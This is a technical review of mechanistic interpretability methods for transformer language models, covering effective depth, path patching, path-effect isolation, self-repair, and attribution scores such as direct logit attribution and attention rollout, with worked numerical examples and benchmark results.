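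Unrelated updates of equal size give an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$, which is less than 2 for any number of layers and would be 1.94 for a 32-layer model. Gahtan and colleagues found values 20% to 44% below this reference in 15 of 16 language models. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it after they corrected for the model's unusually large vectors at the first token.

Training changes these values little. The 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while a 24-layer Qwen model scored about 1.1 after training and 1.5 with random weights. Most of the gap between a model's number of layers and its effective depth therefore comes from accumulation, and most of the rest comes from similarities between the updates. Neither accumulation nor similarity between updates shows that the layers are unused.

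The measure also can't distinguish short paths from long ones. If two networks have the same streams after every layer, they have the same effective depth, even if one produces its updates through single heads and the other through long chains.

### Loss and averaging over similar layers

Layers that make similar updates can still be useful, because averaging several noisy estimates reduces error. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that language models use most of their layers for this kind of averaging. They compare this explanation with two alternatives, that layers build increasingly abstract features or that they take small steps along a smooth trajectory.

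Suppose each of $\ell$ layers estimates the whole required change with an independent error, and the network averages the estimates. The error of the average typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should be proportional to $1/\ell$.

The researchers tested this on about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models, which vary in size and amount of training data. They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data, and found that the depth term fell as $1/\ell^{1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. This is consistent with averaging, but they based the formula on earlier findings rather than deriving it from first principles.

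They also measured the angle by which each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across deeper Pythia models, the angles shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the extra layers instead built more abstract features, the earlier layers should behave alike in deep and shallow models.

Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth trajectory. This is compatible with the similar updates that Gahtan and colleagues found, because their similarity measure ignores rotations. Two layers can score as similar if they distinguish the same passages but write the result in different directions.

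To separate averaging from smooth trajectories, the researchers trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. The loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$ when the layers of the larger network had unrelated weights. When all its layers had the same weights, which produces a smooth trajectory, the loss fell as $1/\ell$ early in training but eventually as $1/\ell^3$.

When the target probabilities were sharply peaked, the exponent was still close to 1 after 40,000 training steps. The exponent in language models is therefore evidence against smooth trajectories only if those models have trained for long enough. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

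If the averaging explanation is right, extra layers mostly add alternative paths without making the necessary ones longer. The necessary paths could still be fairly long, though. The researchers suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, and that averaging happens within each one.

They found signs of two such groups in Pythia-12B. They corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location, then restored the stream at one token and one layer at a time to see where this recovered the answer, "Seattle". An earlier group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the building, and a later group seemed to extract the city.

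A network with five such groups might need a chain of five steps, whether it had ten layers or a hundred. Some of these steps might only direct later attention, so the path that carries the answer could be shorter than the chain. The loss curve would look the same whether or not the path was shorter.

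## Removing or replacing a path instead of isolating it

Deleting a layer removes paths of many lengths at once, so it can't show whether a network needs one particular path. To find that out, an experimenter has to remove or replace only that path's contribution.

In an attention-only network with frozen attention, this takes no new computation. If $F$ is the final residual stream and $t$ is the path's term, isolation gives the readout $t$ and deletion gives it $F - t$. The term is the same in both tests, and only the context in which the readout receives it differs. If $g$ is the score of the correct label, the gap between the two measured effects is

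$$[g(F) - g(F-t)] - [g(t) - g(0)] .$$

The gap is zero if the readout is linear apart from a fixed offset. Normalization can make it nonzero, and so can counting only whether the top label is correct, which is why one path in the earlier three-path example ranked first in isolation and last under deletion.

Isolating and deleting a path differ even more in nonlinear blocks, because there is no longer a single term to keep or remove. Suppose again that 3 and −2 arrive at a ReLU, which outputs 1. Isolating the 3 gives 3, but deleting it lowers the output only from 1 to 0. Isolating the −2 gives 0, but deleting it raises the output from 1 to 3. The isolated values add up to 3, and the drops in output from deletion (1 and −2) add up to −1, so neither sum equals the actual output.

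*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured a gap of this kind for whole attention heads in GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires choosing between two names. One experiment ran the model on a normal prompt and replaced one head's output with its output from a prompt in which no name repeats. The other ran the model on the altered prompt and restored the head's normal output, which is closer to isolation. For one of the main copying heads, restoring its output raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, while replacing its output in the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29.

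The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 across all heads, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.92. Smaller changes to the input allow less interaction, so agreement between the two tests depends on the prompts as well as the model.

### Path patching

Path patching replaces what flows along chosen paths with what would flow there on a different input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, gave it a general form that also works with nonlinear blocks. A network with two blocks and skip connections computes

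$$f_2(f_1(x) + x) + f_1(x) + x .$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path. They give every occurrence its own copy:

$$f_2(f_1(x_3) + x_2) + f_1(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Changing only $x_3$ to the other input, called the counterfactual, replaces just the path through both blocks. This avoids dividing the nonlinear block's output among its inputs.

Take $f_1(x) = x - 5$, let $f_2$ be the ReLU, and use 3 as the normal input and 4 as the counterfactual.

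| Replacement | Paths changed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| The path through both blocks | 1 | 3 |
| The output of block 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The output of block 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The whole input | 4 | 6 |

Replacing the output of block 1 also changes what it sends straight to the readout, and replacing the output of block 2 also changes the path that skips block 1. In deeper networks, even a single connection between two components is part of many paths. For example, in a six-layer network with two heads per layer, the connection between two heads in neighbouring layers is part of 81 of the 729 paths.

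Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Path patching can therefore test the connections that determine where a head attends, which isolating a path with frozen attention cannot do.

Researchers can test a set of paths by keeping the normal input on those paths and putting the counterfactual input on all the others. They compare the average change in the output with the average change when every path gets the counterfactual input. If the output changes by 0.2 when the set keeps its normal input and by 0.8 when every path gets the counterfactual, the set explains 75% of the behaviour.

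They applied this to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using unrelated text as the counterfactual. In the simplest account, a previous-token head supplies the keys, and the queries and values come straight from the embeddings. This explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. The figure rose to 48.6%, mainly because they added paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and then to 55.2% when they let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one. It reached 73.5% after they allowed for one of the heads also copying tokens that tend to repeat.

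One of these tests is directly relevant to path length. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced the two-head paths that end in an induction head by changing only the values that had passed through a first-layer head, leaving the induction heads' queries and keys alone. The remaining paths explained 64.1% of the effect. Restoring only the two-head paths in which the first head could read the token at its own position raised this to 86.2%.

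Two-head paths therefore mattered for this model's predictions, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that they had a small effect in a similar model. Differences in measurement could explain this. Elhage and colleagues left the paths out and measured the change in average loss, in which improvements on some tokens offset damage on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced the paths with content from other texts, which can push the model toward wrong predictions, and averaged the absolute change at each token.

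A high score for a set of paths shows that the set is sufficient, but the other paths may also be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With nine voters, any five explain the result completely, and the remaining four would also explain it if combined with one of those five.

### Following a change along one path

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less compute-intensive method for removing or replacing a single path. IPE stands for "Isolating Path Effects", but the method measures what changes in the complete network when one path is missing, so it is a form of deletion.

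Take a path from component $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the readout. Let $x_b$ be the normal input of $b$ and $f_b$ the function it computes, and likewise for the others. The calculation follows the change in each message:

1. Removing the message from $a$ changes the input of $b$ by $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$.
2. The output of $b$ then changes by $\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$.
3. The output of $c$ changes by $\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)$.
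4. Adding $\Delta m_c$ to the normal final stream gives the output without the path.

To replace the path instead, we use $\Delta m_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a)$ in the first step, where $x_a'$ is the counterfactual input. In the two-block example, raising the input by 1 raises block 1's output by 1. The ReLU's input then rises from 1 to 2 and the final output from 2 to 3, the same result as path patching.

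IPE and path patching give the same result for any single path. Brunello and colleagues say that path patching, unlike IPE, changes several paths that share connections. This is true of simpler versions of path patching, but not of the general form, which uses separate copies of the input. IPE's advantage is instead that it reruns only the components on the path.

If every component on the path is linear, $f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$ is $f_b(\Delta m_a)$, and the final change equals the negative of the term that isolation would keep. In a real model, a head that receives a changed input also computes a new attention pattern, so the measured effect includes the effect of attending to different positions.

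Even a small language model has far too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues start at the readout and work backwards. They measure the effect of each component that feeds the readout, discard components whose effect is below a threshold, and extend the remaining paths one component at a time until they reach the embeddings. The score of an unfinished path includes everything its earliest component sends along it, regardless of where that component's input came from.

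The search relies on the assumption that a complete path never matters more than its unfinished part, which is false when paths cancel out. For example, if one path through a head adds 5 points to the correct answer and another subtracts 5, the head's total effect is zero, and the search drops the head before finding either path. The search by Liu and colleagues described earlier avoids this by calculating an upper limit for every possible completion.

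Brunello and colleagues justify their shortcut by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. IPE's results therefore can't be used as evidence for that observation. A long path has to pass the threshold at every step, so the search would return few long paths even if many of them mattered.

### How well the recovered paths fit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, IPE recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit for the task with two names, but only 47.6% of its connections. These percentages don't penalize false positives, so a search that returned every component and connection would score 100% on both. They are stronger evidence that IPE misses few important heads than that it identifies the right paths.

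Brunello and colleagues also entered IPE in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests ranked lists of connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections, replaces the activations passing through the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt, and measures the share of the model's performance that remains. The circuit performance ratio averages this share over circuits of different sizes, so a method scores 1 if its circuits match the full model at every size.

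| Method | GPT-2, two names | Qwen-2.5, two names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| IPE, plain removal | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Best other method | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.17 |

A ratio of 2.24 means that the circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did, perhaps because they left out components that work against that answer. A ratio this far above 1 is not a close match to the model. Yet IPE with counterfactuals scored only 0.02 on the benchmark's second measure, the average distance from the full model's performance. The same series of circuits can't average 2.24 times the model's performance and also average a distance of 0.02 from it, so the two scores presumably come from different rankings.

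Counterfactuals tripled the ratio on GPT-2 but only slightly improved recovery of the known circuit, so much of the gain probably comes from searching with the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses for scoring. The benchmark also doesn't test individual paths, so Brunello and colleagues had to convert their results by giving each connection the sum of its paths' scores.

They suspect the results on Qwen-2.5 were weak because the search found too few connections in a model with more layers. The search would find more with a lower threshold, but the computation required grows exponentially.

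### Splitting MLPs into skill paths

IPE runs each MLP on its whole input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to split the MLP's output instead. If attention adds $\mathrm{attn}(X)$ to the stream $X$, they write

$$\mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn}(X) + X) = \mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn}(X)) + \mathrm{mlp}(X) + \mathrm{Cps}(X) ,$$

where the compensation term $\mathrm{Cps}(X)$ is whatever makes the two sides equal. In the ReLU example, it is the remainder of −2 that belonged to neither number.

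Splitting the attention output by head as well gives 29 components for each layer of GPT-2 Small. These are the unchanged input, 12 heads, the MLP applied to the input, the MLP applied to each head's output, two compensation terms and a bias. They add up exactly to the layer's output.

Chen and colleagues call the result fully linear and argue that removing a path leaves everything outside it unaffected. But the sum is exact only because the compensation terms, which don't belong to any path, account for the interactions. The stream $X$ already combines the outputs of all earlier layers, and $\mathrm{mlp}(X)$ is still a nonlinear function of that combination, so the method separates the routes within a layer but not complete paths through several layers.

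One way to find the paths behind a skill, such as copying a repeated sequence, is to prune the model to a circuit for small batches of texts. The pruning is repeated on two altered versions of each text, one meant to remove only the skill and one meant to keep only what the last token predicts by itself. A path counts as part of the skill if it often appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the others.

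They then removed paths and checked how often the output stayed the same. The output was unchanged for 46–62% of texts, depending on the skill, after they removed 50 random paths from the circuit, and for 18–30% after they removed 500. Removing the 325 to 622 paths of a skill left the output unchanged for at most 8% of texts, so these paths clearly matter more than random ones.

However, removing one skill's paths did about as much damage on the texts for other skills. Chen and colleagues argue that the skills build on one another, which would explain some of this. But the test included no unrelated skill that should have survived the removal, so it doesn't show that the paths are specific to the skills they are named after.

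### What goes in the path's place

Deleting a path always means replacing its value with another, even if only zero, and the choice of replacement affects what the experiment tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 30-", which it completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one head lowered this to 82.5%. Replacing that input with one from a prompt containing a different number left it almost unchanged, at 88.0%.

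The head may help the model recognize that a number comes next, which noise disrupts but a different number does not. An experimenter studying how the model uses the number's size would want the result from the different number, because it leaves out everything the two prompts share.

The choice of replacement activity matters more when many connections are replaced. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits by replacing the activity outside them with activity from an altered prompt. When it used average activity instead, accuracy on one task fell to 0.00 for the circuits in two models, while a third model's circuit still scored 0.92.

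For sets of components, researchers usually express the results of isolation and deletion as two ratios. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance, $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when nothing does. Completeness applies the same ratio to everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

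A circuit's faithfulness and completeness need not add up to 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit in GPT-2 Small lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, while replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 and replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore 0.61 and its completeness −0.29. The other heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it has been replaced, so their effect in one case would be a poor guide to their effect in the other.

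### Self-repair

When a component is missing, later ones can make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this self-repair for individual attention heads, defining it as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

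McGrath and colleagues studied factual prompts and whole layers. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization. If $S$ is the divisor in the normal run and $S'$ the divisor after the head's removal, and no later component responds, the score changes by

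$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE} ,$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which makes $S'$ smaller and enlarges everything that remains. With an original score of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% of the time when they used its average output, and every time when they used zero. Deleting a path can therefore trigger some self-repair even in an attention-only network with frozen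 patterns, unless the experimenter also freezes the final divisor.

Another cause is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the correct answer's score, which causes a later MLP to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The head affects the score through two paths, +1 directly and −0.7 through the MLP, and their partial cancellation can be mistaken for compensation. Deleting only the direct path would lower the score by the full point.

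Attention heads can also compensate for removed components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed the three main heads that copy the correct name when GPT-2 Small does the task with two names. Two later heads that normally reduce the model's prediction of that name accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

IPE avoids most self-repair because components off the path keep their normal outputs. Its scores therefore measure what a path contributes while the rest of the network stays unchanged. They don't predict what the model would do if the path were removed and every later component could respond.

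### Taking interactions into account

Finding backup components requires testing combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes a set of known important heads and ranks the others by how much more their removal matters once those heads are gone. This recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, but it requires knowing the important heads in advance.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions without that knowledge, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

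Researchers can hold some of a transformer's later heads at their normal outputs so that those heads can't compensate for changes to earlier ones. Heads held this way are called witnesses. When groups of heads in GPT-2 Small were scored without witnesses, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 on the correct name's lead and the main copying heads only 0.14. With witnesses, the main copying heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

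Nobody knows in advance which witnesses to choose, so the full method averages over random choices. It also replaces heads in groups, because replacing a main head and its backup together shows their joint effect. The algorithm starts with large groups, learns which heads tend to make a group important, and gradually shrinks the groups to separate those heads from the rest.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. Their scores favour small circuits and have a maximum of 1. With one group of settings per model, the method averaged 0.65 for the damage from removing a circuit and 0.59 for faithfulness, while testing heads one at a time averaged 0.64 and 0.59. Choosing settings separately for each task raised the method's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, though picking the best of many runs can inflate a score. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered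 every score on GPT-2 and Llama. Interactions distort the scores of particular heads, but correcting for them hardly improved the circuits on average.

Matryoshka Attribution trains by replacing everything outside the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues train by replacing the circuit itself. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution found the more faithful circuit in eight, but removing the circuit found by Vaidyanathan and colleagues did more damage in 12. Searching for components that work well alone evidently leads to a somewhat different set than searching for components the model can't do without.

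### Components, connections and paths

A circuit's apparent faithfulness also depends on how much of the model the test actually removes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They used five sets of tokens, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, then took the connections shared by the circuits for all five sets.

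They tested this shared core in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. Source-level evaluation, which they describe as more common, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The core scored 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

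Testing complete paths would be even stricter than testing connections. Suppose we want to keep only the paths A–C–D and B–C–E. We need the connections A–C, B–C, C–D and C–E, but these also allow the paths A–C–E and B–C–D. A faithful set of connections therefore doesn't show which complete paths the model uses.

Testing whole heads and MLPs can also make circuits look less specialized than they are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of heads and whole MLPs with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. With one discovery method, removing a task's own head-and-MLP circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next. In a typical example's circuit, only about 4% of the neurons recurred in at least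 half of the examples, compared with 89% of the heads and MLPs. If paths vary between examples as neurons do, averaging their effects over many inputs could hide paths that are essential for only a few inputs.

Even a strict test may not identify a unique circuit. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, three circuits extracted for the same frequency range shared only 21–27% of their connections, yet performed equally well on one another's test data. Removing a circuit almost always reduced accuracy to zero, so each one passed a test of necessity as well as performing well alone. But that test removes all of a circuit's connections at once, so it doesn't show that each connection is necessary. Many could have substitutes that the extraction happened to leave out.

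## Attribution scores and how they group paths

Testing paths or connections one at a time takes many runs of a model, so researchers often score larger units from one or two runs. In an attention-only network with frozen attention, most of these attribution scores are sums over the same path outputs that isolation uses. The methods differ in which paths they add together and how they weight each path, so two methods can rank the same heads differently without either being wrong.

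### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores a head by its direct contribution to each possible answer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used this method to study a transformer that places digits in a grid. One head raised the scores of digits missing from the columns it attended to and lowered the scores of digits already there.

The method groups paths by their last head. In a six-layer network with two heads per layer, a head in layer 6 ends $3^5 = 243$ paths. One of these has length one, and 192 have length four or more. A head in layer 1 ends only one path. The 12 heads together end 728 paths, and the direct path makes 729, so the method counts every path exactly once. But a high score for a late head doesn't show whether short or long paths produced it.

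Giving all the credit to the last component in a path favours late layers. In a model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components of the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

A head can also matter when its direct contribution is zero. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics and found late heads in a Gemma model that added nothing directly to the lead of the written sign. Removing them changed that lead because they act through later MLPs.

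Early heads can also matter only through their combined effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced part of a model's performance to the early layers but could not assign it to particular heads. That part was the sum of about 600 effects of a few thousandths each, which a ranking of single heads would miss.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout estimates how much each input position contributes to each position at the end. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, give the attention pattern and the skip connection equal weight in every layer and multiply the layers together:

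$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A_L\right) \cdots \left(\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A_1\right) .$$

Here $A_l$ is the attention pattern averaged over all heads in layer $l$. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the formula amounts to multiplying the weights along each route between two positions and adding up the products.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every choice of layers to skip. Each term is $1/2^L$ times a product of attention patterns, and the rows of such a product sum to one. The paths of length $l$ therefore have a total weight of

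$$\binom{L}{l}\frac{1}{2^L} .$$

With six layers, rollout gives 9% of the total weight to paths of length one, 31% to paths of length three and 1.6% to paths of length six. With two heads per layer, averaging the heads also halves a path's weight for every head it goes through. The proportions for each length are the same for every input, before and after training, so rollout can't provide evidence about which path lengths matter. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) writes each layer as $I + A$ instead, which multiplies every weight by $2^L$ but leaves the proportions unchanged.

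Rollout also does not use the matrices $W$. In the earlier numerical example, where both heads at position two split their attention evenly, rollout attributes 44% of the result at position two to position one. This happens to match the true share, because the final number is 2 times the first input plus 2.5 times the second. But if we change $W_2$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the final number becomes 1.5 times the second input, and rollout still attributes 44% to position one even though the first input has no effect.

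A similar error appears with DINOv2-L, a trained 24-layer image model. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) calculated the model's rollout and found a contraction coefficient of 0.0022. If tokens mixed as the rollout implies, at most 0.22% of the spread between them would survive. But the model's features work well for labelling individual pixels, which would be impossible if the tokens had become interchangeable.

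The explanation must lie in what rollout omits or fixes in advance. It omits the value matrices, MLPs and normalization, and it weights each attention layer's output by one half, whereas DINOv2 uses learned factors. With 24 layers, rollout gives all paths through five or fewer layers a combined weight of 0.3%. If the model preserves the differences between tokens mainly through such paths, rollout scores would barely reflect this.

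*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) analyses GAE, a variant that first multiplies each attention pattern by its positive gradient with respect to the output. Path weights then depend on what the network learned. But GAE discards negative gradients, so it can't represent paths that cancel.

### Gradients and edge attribution

A common attribution score multiplies a head's output by a gradient, which measures how the output score responds to a small change in the head's output. With attention and normalization frozen, the rest of the network is linear, so the attribution score exactly equals the summed contributions of all paths through the head. It also equals the drop in the output score when we delete the head.

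In the six-layer network, every head lies on 243 paths, so gradient scores don't favour late layers in the way that direct contributions do. However, they count a path once for each head on it. In the numerical example, we can treat the final number at position two as the score:

| | Direct contribution | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Head 2 | 4 | 4 |

Head 1's gradient score is higher than its direct contribution by 2.5, the output of the path through both heads. Both of head 2's scores already include that path. The direct contributions and the input of 4 add up to the full output of 14, but using gradient scores instead of direct contributions makes the total 2.5 too high. Adding gradient scores across heads counts each path once for every head it passes through, so the scores don't divide the output among the heads.

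Edge attribution patching uses gradients to score the connections between components. Brunello and colleagues describe it as a linear approximation to patching. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the normal input, $z_u'$ its output on a counterfactual input and $x_v$ the input to component $v$, the score of the connection is

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} ,$$

where $m$ is the measure of performance. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every connection. With frozen attention and normalization, the score is the exact change carried by all the paths through that connection.

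The approximation can be poor when attention can change. In the induction example, the first head raises one attention score from 0 to 5, which raises the weight on B from 0.2 to 0.974. The softmax is nearly flat at that point, with a slope of 0.026. The gradient from the normal run therefore gives a predicted fall in the weight of about 0.13 when the first head is removed, but the true fall is 0.77. With frozen attention, the predicted fall would be zero.

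A variant that uses integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the normal and the counterfactual activity. In the induction example, averaging the slopes at scores of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 predicts a fall of 0.78, which is nearly correct.

The circuit performance ratios that Brunello and colleagues list for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark show how much this can matter:

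| Method | GPT-2, two names | Qwen-2.5, two names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Actual patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

For Qwen-2.5 on the two-name task, the plain gradient did no better than a random ranking, which scored 0.28. Integrated gradients fixed this, but made the result on multiple-choice questions slightly worse. On the two-name task, they also scored higher than the actual patching they approximate. This is possible because the benchmark removes many connections at once, while patching measures the effect of replacing each one separately, so accurate scores for individual connections don't guarantee the best set.

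Including the gradient through queries and keys doesn't always help either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested this in an image transformer, using 565 test images. Passing the gradient through the whole attention block, instead of only through the values, made the attributions worse on all three measures of how well they located the object, and didn't make them more faithful to the model in any setting tested. A local gradient measures the effect of a small shift in attention, which may differ greatly from what attention contributed.

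### Single components that beat the whole model

Direct contributions can be scored for accuracy just as isolated paths can. In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) did this for every attention head and MLP in four language models. The models classified texts after seeing three or four labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers multiplied each component's direct contribution by the output vectors of the label words and took the highest-scoring label as the component's prediction. They used eight tasks, 15 prompts per task and 2,000 test texts with balanced labels.

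The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, on which guessing would score 41.7%.

| Model | Full model | Best component | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2% | 66.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0% | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 77.0% | 16.0% |

Chang and colleagues picked the best and worst components on the test set, which exaggerates how good and bad they are. In an untrained Llama-2-7B, the best component scored 55.2% on two-way sentiment classification of film reviews, so choosing the best of about a thousand components added roughly five points to chance accuracy. This selection effect can't explain the 91.7% that the best component of the trained model reached on the same task, but it could explain the small leads in Mistral and Llama-3.

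A fairer test is to choose the component on one dataset and score it on another. The Llama-2-7B component chosen on film reviews classified 94.9% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 84.7% for the full model. For Llama-3-8B, the full model did better, with 97.8% compared with 95.9% for the component. Single components seem to have a large advantage mainly where the full model does badly.

A full model can do badly because its other components are biased towards one label. Between 23% and 30% of components, depending on the model, always predicted the same label. These components score exactly at chance on balanced data, but their combined bias can still push the full model towards a wrong answer.

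Chang and colleagues also learned a separate weight for each component's direct contribution. With 24 labelled examples, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B to 69.8%, compared with 63.8% when all 24 were placed in the prompt. Adjusting only the label probabilities raised accuracy to 67.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from correcting a general preference for certain labels rather than from finding the best components.

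Scoring far below chance requires information about the answer. On the film reviews, the worst component of Llama-2-7B was right 12% of the time, so reversing its predictions would make it right 88% of the time. Three of the five worst heads usually attended more to the correct label in the prompt's examples than to the wrong one, but lowered the score of the label they attended to.

Reversing the task had a similar effect. Mistral scored 76.8% when asked to choose the more sensible of two explanations and 40.6% when asked for the less sensible one. The component that was worst at the first task scored 58.7% on the second. The model evidently contained the information but did not use it as instructed.

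Component accuracies were less stable across prompt templates than across sets of examples. Their average correlation was 0.34 between randomly chosen templates and 0.80 between different sets of examples.

These accuracies do not measure path length. Even ignoring MLPs, about $10^{47}$ paths end at each head in the last layer of Llama-2-7B, and most of them are long. A component that is more accurate than the full model adds one accurate vector to the residual stream, but it may need most of the network to compute that vector, so it is not a simple circuit that works by itself.

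### Removing and reweighting components

Chang and colleagues also checked whether accurate components are necessary. Setting the outputs of the 50 most accurate components of Llama-2-7B to zero lowered the model's accuracy on film reviews from 75.8% to 53.4%. Doing the same to the 50 least accurate lowered it only to 72.3%.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of removing the most accurate components depends on the task. They used the same method on Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on medical text. When the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, removing the 20 most accurate components brought both down to chance, while removing random ones did much less damage. When the models had to judge whether a word was jargon, removing the most accurate components did little more harm than removing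 random ones.

Reweighting raised the medical model's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1% but lowered the general model's from 58.8% to 57.8%. In the medical model, it reduced one head's weight almost to zero, although that head was among the most accurate at choosing definitions. A head's accuracy therefore depends on the task as well as the head.

Scaling a head's output before later layers use it groups paths differently from the weights of Chang and colleagues, which rescale only the paths that end with the head. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each head's output by a learned number in this way in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*. If attention were frozen and the model had no MLPs or normalization, this would rescale every path through the head. A path through two heads with factors of 1.5 and 0.8 would be scaled by their product,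 1.2.

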